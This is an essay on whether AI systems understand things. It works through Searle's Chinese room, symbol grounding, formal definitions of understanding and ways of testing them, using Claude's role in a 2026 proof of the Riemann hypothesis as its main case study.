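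His later statements of the argument have three premises, all of which appear in a passage from 2010 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols, whatever the symbols mean and whatever the computer is made of.
2. Minds have content. A thought about a hamburger is about something.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.

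Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, because form is not enough for content. His Chinese room thought experiment is meant to support that last claim, the third premise of his argument. He imagines himself in the room with the whole program, still lacking the content.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well and German even less. But he insists that some things, such as his car and his adding machine, clearly understand nothing at all, and he includes the computer among them. He thinks this holds whether the rule book is compact or a gigantic list like Block's.

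**The systems reply** challenges the support for the third premise. On this view, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, and that system also includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

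John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process running in the man's head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy argued that Jekyll does if certain other conditions are met. The philosopher David Cole later used examples, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to show that whoever is answering the questions, if anyone is, is not the man. If someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. If the same room also answered questions in Korean, the Korean answers might express different memories and deny any knowledge of Chinese.

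Searle finds it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could produce a second mind. He also objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. This second objection is fair, and the systems reply does not show that anything in the room understands. But the reply does block Searle's inference, because the third premise requires the room to contain no understanding of Chinese, and the man can report only on his own understanding.

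His report may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could do what he describes. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A man working by hand at one operation per second would take about 4,400 years to produce one token. Our sense that nothing in the room understands comes from imagining a man with a book and a few slips of paper, which is a poor picture of a calculation this large.

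**The brain-simulator reply** is an objection to the third premise. Suppose the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads the story. If she understands, it seems arbitrary to deny that the program does. Searle replies by imagining a man who opens and closes the valves in a huge network of water pipes, with each connection corresponding to a synapse. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts. He compares it to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

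Searle's comparison of simulated understanding to simulated rain does not settle much, because some simulations do have the property they simulate. A simulated adding machine adds, for example. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is like rain, which a simulation does not produce, or like addition, which it does. An ability-based account makes understanding like addition by definition, so its supporters cannot use the example of addition against Searle without assuming what he denies.

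Defenders of **the robot reply** accept that form alone is not enough. People know what hamburgers are because they have seen, made and tasted them, so these defenders propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. The first premise is then true of the program but not of the robot, which also has causal connections to hamburgers. Searle says this concedes that understanding takes more than symbols. He adds that if he sat inside the robot's head, the camera would only send him more symbols he could not read. His critics answer, as before, that the robot might understand even if the man inside it does not. The philosopher Margaret Boden says Searle's argument makes a category mistake, since people understand English and their brains do not.

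The philosopher David Chalmers challenges the first premise with a parody: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is confusing the recipe with the baking. Similarly, a program on paper is purely formal, but a running program is a physical process in which one state causes another, and the premises do not rule out that this process has content.

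Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, point out that everything from old rule-based programs to neural networks comes down to a series of simple computational steps. They conclude that we can explain what these machines do without crediting them with understanding. This is true at the level of the steps, but one could also describe a brain neuron by neuron without mentioning understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticize such attempts to debunk all talk of mental states in language models.

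Searle's room matters most to these definitions where they depend on answers. Given suitable questions and marks, the man and his rule book together would satisfy Leyton-Brown and Shoham's two conditions for understanding Chinese stories. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would accept that result, while Searle would take it as proof that their definition is wrong. They need not give up the definition, because the third premise of his argument remains unproved. But he raises a question that their conditions leave out, which is whether the symbols mean anything to the system that uses them.

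### What the symbols stand for

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol-grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would find every symbol defined only by more symbols they didn't understand. Harnad argued that some symbols must be connected directly to the ability to identify things by sight and the other senses. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, "zebra" can get its meaning from the description "a horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra can use that description to recognise one.

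Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them, and it handles small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has just invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that meaning cannot be learned from the form of language alone.

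The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has not held up for language models, which readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller's octopus learned only from two islanders' chatter, whereas the models were trained on many accounts of bears by people who have met them. Many current models also train on pictures as well as text. The claim about meaning is harder to test, because no number of good answers would refute it. Someone who holds it can say that the models have learned extremely well which words go with "bear" but still do not mean bears when they use the word.

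One reply is that a word's reference need not come from the person using it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because his use of the word was connected to its use by people who could tell them apart. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested that a language model's words may refer in the same way. The model got "elm" from text by people who were writing about elms, and that history may be enough to connect the word to the trees. By contrast, Putnam held that an ant whose tracks in the sand happen to look like Winston Churchill has not drawn him, because the ant has no such connection to Churchill.

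The argument that a model's words borrow their reference from other speakers is a good answer to the claim that those words are about nothing, but a weaker answer to the claim that the model does not understand. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he knew hardly anything that distinguished them from beeches. A system can borrow reference in this way, but it cannot borrow the ability to recognise an elm or to say what would happen if its bark were stripped. A model could therefore refer to things without understanding them. If it had learned the structure of a subject from unlabelled measurements, it could also have much of the understanding but lack the reference.

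Definitions that mention only a set of inputs don't cover what the inputs represent or what a change in them means. For example, the digits in the set {001, 010, 100, 111} could be the positions of three switches on a staircase, wired so that the lamp is on when an odd number of them are up. They could also be a two-bit message with a third bit added to make the number of 1s odd, so that a receiver can detect an error. The parity coordinate gives the same complete model in both cases. Flipping one digit takes the string out of the set, which means that the lamp goes out in the first case and that the message was corrupted in transmission in the second. A person who had only the coordinates could not tell which of these had happened.

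Jakovac and colleagues could reply that their definition concerns the set itself, so whoever has the parity coordinate understands these four strings, and understanding lamps is a separate matter. That reply is consistent, but it means that a complete model of cat pictures gives an understanding of cat pictures and not of cats. In their physics example, the connection to the world comes from the physicist, who knows that *h* is the height of a slope and has measured it.

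In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test, the examiner connects the answers to the world, because she marks an answer about elms by what is true of elms. A count of bits makes no such connection, as the stenographer's shorthand showed. Freeborn's definition is the only one of the four that explicitly requires grounding, because it includes a condition of stable links. Harnad would probably want more than links that engineers have built into the software, since in his view the symbols have to mean something to the system itself.

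### Whether understanding has to be felt

A widow who tells a friend "You don't understand" may mean that the friend, if she has never lost anyone close, doesn't know what it is like. The friend may still know how long grief tends to last and what helps, and could even predict what the widow will say next. The philosopher Frank Jackson made the general point in 1982 with an imaginary scientist, Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour from inside a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn something. If so, the correct descriptions she had learned left out something about colour.

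One answer is that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now recognise red at a glance, imagine it and remember it. On this view, the widow's friend lacks the ability to imagine grief from the inside, and an ability-based account could in principle include that ability. But it is hard to say what would count as a machine having it. A model could describe grief well enough to move a widow, and we still would not know whether it had imagined anything.

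The case for experience also extends to subjects other than feelings. Chen and colleagues describe a debate in which earlier philosophers tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, while some recent ones think it requires something like conscious imagining. In their example, you may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The cube root of 1,300,000 is about 109, so if the Sun were a ball 22 centimetres wide, the Earth would be about two millimetres across. A program can do this calculation and use the result correctly, for instance to work out how many Earths would fit side by side across the Sun. Seeing the peppercorn may add something to that, but it is hard to name a question about the Sun and the Earth that it would help answer.

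The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone understands. Rozenblit and Keil's participants felt that they understood zippers until they tried to explain them, and *The Flatland Fallacy* cites evidence that people often feel strongly that they know something they then fail to recall. So the feeling is not enough for understanding, but experience could still be necessary, since something can be required without being a reliable sign. A better argument against requiring experience is that a person who understands calculus still understands it in dreamless sleep, so understanding does not require any particular experience at the time. At most, it requires that the person can have such experiences or once had them.

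In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. He uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley claims that where understanding does depend on consciousness, it depends on access consciousness. He also claims that current AI models can have what this requires, but not that they feel anything.

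He thinks people resist this because they picture the mind as a theatre with a little observer inside, who has to watch every thought for it to be real. He also compares "understand" with other words that used to apply only to people and animals. We now say a forklift lifts things, and "computer" was once a job title. His rule is that using a human word for a machine is wrong if it implies abilities the machine lacks, and avoiding the word is equally wrong if that implies the machine lacks abilities it has. He thinks the second mistake matters because people who say AI cannot really think go on to conclude that it will never discover anything new.

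The forklift comparison does not settle Searle's objection, because he would say that understanding, unlike lifting, involves more than the result. Masley's rule is still useful to someone undecided on this point, because its application depends on what is being understood. Saying that a model understands a proof mainly implies that it can find gaps in the proof, explain the steps and adapt them. Saying that it understands your grief may also imply that it has felt something similar, and if it has not, the word is misleading. The survey results fit this distinction, since people rated language models well above the middle of the scale for knowing and reasoning in some conditions and near the bottom for emotions.

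Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more lifelike. This is close to Searle's view of the brain. It counts against machine understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's original 1980 argument does not directly support his later move from understanding to consciousness. Someone could therefore accept Seth's account of consciousness and still agree with Masley about proofs.

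### Which everyday marks the definitions capture

In everyday use, people seem to expect understanding to involve an explanation with some depth, help with related problems, a connection to the things being understood and, for some subjects, experience. The formal definitions cover some of these better than others.

| Everyday mark | Coordinates for a set | Answers to questions | Compression | Freeborn's internal model |
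|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of explanation | no | if the scope includes follow-up questions | partly | partly |
| Help with neighbouring problems | no | only within the scope | partly | not required |
| Connection to things | no | supplied by the examiner | no | yes |
| Experience | no | no | no | no |

The parity coordinate shows why the first column has no depth. It describes exactly what the four strings have in common but doesn't explain why, which would require mentioning the lamp or the message. Compression does better because a short theory that covers more data usually lets us answer more follow-up questions, though shorthand can be short without helping us answer any. Freeborn's definition allows for the deeper kinds of understanding but doesn't require them.

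Adding conditions could close three of the four gaps. An examiner can write follow-up questions into the scope, widen it to include neighbouring problems, and require links like Freeborn's. The 2020 definition would need the most additions, because it was built to describe sets without specifying what they contain. The fourth gap, experience, is different because nobody has an accepted way to measure it. Leaving it out matters little for proofs, orbits and street maps, where the everyday word "understanding" seems not to require it, but for grief and love it may be most of what people mean by the word.

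## Judging an AI system by these definitions

Since the definitions can disagree about the same machine, anyone who wants to judge one has to settle a few things before looking at the evidence. Chen and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Name the system.
2. Name the target.
3. Choose a notion of understanding. It may concern internal properties, abilities or both, and it may also require a certain history or experience.
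4. Check that the evidence suits this notion and covers the whole claim. If it does not, narrow the system or the target.
5. Judge whether the system understands the target.

Even the first step can be difficult with a commercial product, because what looks like one model may be a system that sends each question to one of several models.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the later steps with an AI that is said to understand anxiety. One scientist has found layers inside it that correspond to the main features of anxiety, and another cites its excellent benchmark scores. A third has studied its training and its contact with the world, and a fourth asks whether it can feel anxious. They will misunderstand one another until each says which notion of understanding they hold. This matters if the AI is to prescribe drugs. If the benchmark consisted of written case histories, the fourth step would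 narrow the claim to anxiety as case histories describe it, which is a poor basis for treating a patient who hides her symptoms.

### Five systems under four definitions

The table applies the formal definitions to five systems, each with a target that suits it.

| System | Target | Coordinates for a set | Answers to questions | Compression | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | distances fallen | yes, if complete | yes, if it covers the scope | no | no |
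| Zip program | a novel's plot | no | no | yes, if only bits count | no |
| Formula ½gt² | falls in a vacuum | yes | yes, about distances | yes | yes, if linked to real times and distances |
| Network that predicts orbits | planetary motion | untested | yes for positions, no for forces | depends on whether its weights count | perhaps of orbits, not of gravity |
| Current language model | English text | partly | high average, but probably too many ridiculous answers | yes, if its weights do not count | unsettled |

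The formula passes the first test because it supplies the right coordinates. Suppose we record the time t and distance d of many falls in a vacuum. If we replace d with d − ½gt², the new coordinate is 0 for every fall, while t can take any value.

The language model partly meets the definition, for less obvious reasons. An arithmetic coder can use the model's predictions to encode each text as its own string of bits. If the predictions are accurate, these bits are nearly independent and 0 about as often as 1, much like irrelevant coordinates. But the code has no coordinate that stays fixed for all English text and changes for everything else.

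The last entry is unsettled partly because Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment. He thinks people often confuse whether a model understands human language with whether that gives it an understanding of the world the language describes, though each question needs its own evidence.

The definitions differ most in how they classify the lookup table and the zip program. For the orbit network, the choice of target matters as much as the choice of definition, because the same network succeeds when the target is positions but fails when it is forces.

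### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge found with Claude is a harder case. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into three steps. The first, which is the hard one, is to show that certain sums over the primes up to x stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x, over long stretches of x. The second is to show that a zero with real part above ½ would break this limit. For example, when x is 10¹², √x is a million, but a zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums swing by something like x^0.6, or 16 million. The third step uses the fact that the zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of ½, so if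 none lie to the right, none can lie to the left either.

**The system** could be Claude alone or Claude and Alpöge together. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and believes that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge himself wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because Alpöge guided the work, the proof is evidence about the pair, but this doesn't show that Claude needed all of his guidance. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence about a model working alone. Most came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

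**The target** of understanding could be the theorem, the proof or the surrounding number theory. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show who understands why it is true.

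**Coordinates for a set.** The zeros up to any given height form a finite set. Under the hypothesis, they all share one coordinate, the real part, and differ only in height, just as points on a circle share a distance from the center and differ only in direction. But Riemann had already proposed this description in 1859. The 2020 definition covers only having the right coordinates, not proving them right, so it leaves out most of what the proof achieved.

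**Answers to questions.** Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test needs thousands of randomly drawn questions, and the proof answers only one, which Alpöge chose. A suitable scope would include questions about which steps fail without a given assumption and whether the method works for related functions. There is some evidence of this kind, since the proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function. The hard step uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be. But these are selected successes, and a fair test would also count the bad suggestions. Lean can mark an answer written as a formal theorem, but an expert who already understands the proof has to mark an answer to "Why does this work?"

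**Compression.** On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Its theorems are identical, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all his checks. If understanding is compression, someone came to understand the proof much better in five days. Shortening a proof this much suggests some grasp of which parts it needs, although part of the reduction could come from removing repetition.

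However, Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition for people, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. An even shorter description shows the problem more clearly. A small program could go through all possible Lean proofs in order and stop at the first valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. We now know that it would eventually stop, but someone could write it without understanding anything about zeta functions.

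**Internal model.** Freeborn's condition of stable links is unusually easy to meet here, because Lean's library already defines the zeta function and the checkers apply that definition automatically. Testing whether Claude contains a model of the mathematics, and used it, would take experiments like those on the Othello network, because the code does not contain that evidence. Researchers would have to find Claude's representation of a theta lift, for example, then change it and see whether the next steps of the argument changed to match.

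In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, suggests a less flattering explanation. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more deeply than a person could. But search alone cannot explain the proof. Even with only two choices per line, a proof of 76,000 lines would have 2^76,000 possible versions, so Claude and Alpöge needed some way to tell which directions were promising. They could have used a unified model of the subject or a large collection of local tricks, and the finished proof looks the same either way.

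### What mathematicians have said about it

Most of the public discussion concerns human understanding. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were and put the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Aaronson (2026) joked about a dismissive 2021 name for language models in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Torres reports that he also expects distilling the ideas to take years.

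Alpöge released no written account of the proof. He first said it was over 250,000 pages long, but later said that this was a joke. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the real figure is 60,000.

Mathematicians have begun to write shorter accounts. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality rests on thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Both explain how the theorem follows from the hard estimate but do not fully explain the estimate, so the gap in human understanding lies there.

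De Toffoli and Duede would not call the result a proof, because they require a proof to be shareable, intelligible and a source of human understanding. One difficulty with this definition is that the same 76,000 lines could become a proof later, once somebody had explained them. Human mathematics also sometimes falls short of this standard. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes the observation that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. If the authors as a group understand such a paper, then the system that understands it is the group, and a group could include a machine.

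Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, asks what mathematicians should reward, without redefining proof. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he describes a widespread view among mathematicians that their real aim is human understanding and that new proofs served as a proxy for it. Proofs become a worse proxy when machines produce them without adding to that understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" much as mathematicians now give it for solving an open problem. A similar standard would suit machines. If Claude could explain why someone would try a chain of theta lifts, that would be better evidence of understanding than another million lines of correct code.

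### Tests built for scientific understanding

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues had already proposed a test based on explanation. They built on de Regt's test for whether a theory is intelligible to scientists, and added that an AI with scientific understanding should be able to pass that understanding on to a human expert. In their test, a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a student. A referee then questions both. If the referee cannot find a difference in quality between their explanations in a range of contexts, the teacher has understanding.

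A machine could fail this test because its student was slow, and a good textbook might do much of the teaching. The referee's questions to the teacher help with the second problem, since a textbook cannot answer them. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude would have to teach the hard estimate to a number theorist who could then defend it without help. Rubinstein's guide is a start on something similar, but he also had two other AI systems and his own expertise.

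In 2024, Kristian Barman and colleagues, including de Regt, proposed a benchmark that is easier to mark. Its three kinds of questions test whether a system can retrieve information, arrange it into an explanation, and work out what would happen if circumstances were different. For the barometer, the questions would be what the needle does before a storm, why it does it, and what would happen to the weather if someone moved the needle by hand. The altered environmental science problems described earlier test something close to the third kind, and even the strongest models failed some of them.

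### Why public scores wear out

Any of these tests can lose its value once developers start training towards it. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose half of all systems understand a subject, and 80% of those systems score above 90 on a test, compared with 5% of the rest. A score above 90 then raises the probability that a system understands the subject from 50% to 94%. If developers then train on similar questions until 95% of the systems that understand the subject and 80% of the rest score above 90, the same score raises the probability from 50% to only 54%.

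This can happen without cheating, and even if all the systems have improved. The score is less informative because it no longer separates the two groups. Anyone who equates the score with understanding would have to say that nearly all the systems now understand. Few people accept that when the same systems make mistakes on slightly altered questions, as Chen and colleagues note even top models do.

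Keeping the questions secret prevents a system from memorising them, but it does not stop developers from training on questions of the same kind.

### Changing the cases

Test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other. The shortcut may fail only when conditions change, just as the forecaster's barometer failed only when she carried it up a hill.

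A new case is therefore useful when the shortcut and the real relationship lead to different answers. Photographs of familiar objects from odd angles are such cases for image classifiers, as forced detours were for the taxi networks. To choose them, the examiner needs some idea of which features should and shouldn't matter. Chen and colleagues ask whether this brings ability-based and model-based accounts together in practice. It does to some extent, since the examiner must have a model of the target even if she doesn't require the machine to have one.

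Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers lack adequate methods for judging AI systems. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and proposes adapting methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Psychologists cannot ask a baby what it understands, or assume that it solves a problem as an adult would, so they have to design experiments that rule out other explanations.

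Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, as a cautionary tale. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans was responding to small, unintended movements that people made as he reached the right number. Testing him on thousands more sums under the original conditions would only have strengthened the impression that he could do arithmetic. The corresponding experiment for a language model is to remove cues in the wording while keeping the problem the same, and then to change the answer while keeping the wording nearly the same.

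Unfamiliar tests can also be unfair to machines. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who complains that researchers often compare AI with an idealised human who never makes mistakes. He recommends the approach of comparative psychology, which tries to give each species a fair chance to show what it can do.

### When to look inside

Inspecting a network is most useful when the important cases can't be tested in advance. Freeborn describes a common kind of network whose output is made of flat pieces joined together. With a single input, such as time, the pieces are straight lines. Suppose such a network has learned the distances for falls of up to three seconds almost perfectly. Beyond its last join, it can only continue in a straight line. At three seconds, an object in a vacuum has fallen 44.1 metres and is moving at 29.4 metres per second. If the last piece has that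 slope and has no further joins, the network will predict 132 metres for a fall of six seconds instead of the correct 176. Someone who examined the pieces could calculate this error, which no test up to three seconds would reveal.

Large language models are much harder to examine, but inspection is worth the effort if a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, or if people want to learn from the system. For instance, they may want to learn the strategies that a chess program has discovered, which they couldn't do from a record of its wins.

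### Performance and trust

Chen and colleagues accept that performance may matter most for a system that is only a tool, with understanding just a means to it. The mathematician Kit Yates largely judges the Riemann proof by performance. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he predicts that people will see it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. People can accept both the theorem and the scale of the achievement without deciding whether Claude understands number theory.

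The case for judging by performance alone is strongest here because a separate program can check the result. It is weaker for a doctor's AI model because there may be no such check on its next diagnosis. Even in mathematics, a check covers less than people may assume. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the code's passing did not show that the written argument was correct.

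How far we should rely on a system for questions nobody has asked it yet depends on which target the evidence supports. A number theorist who had proved the Riemann hypothesis would be worth listening to on related conjectures, because people who can do that generally know the field well and can tell when they are guessing. Claude's part in the proof is some reason to take its opinion on those conjectures seriously. But that opinion has no Lean certificate, and the proof is little evidence of how often Claude is wrong without one.
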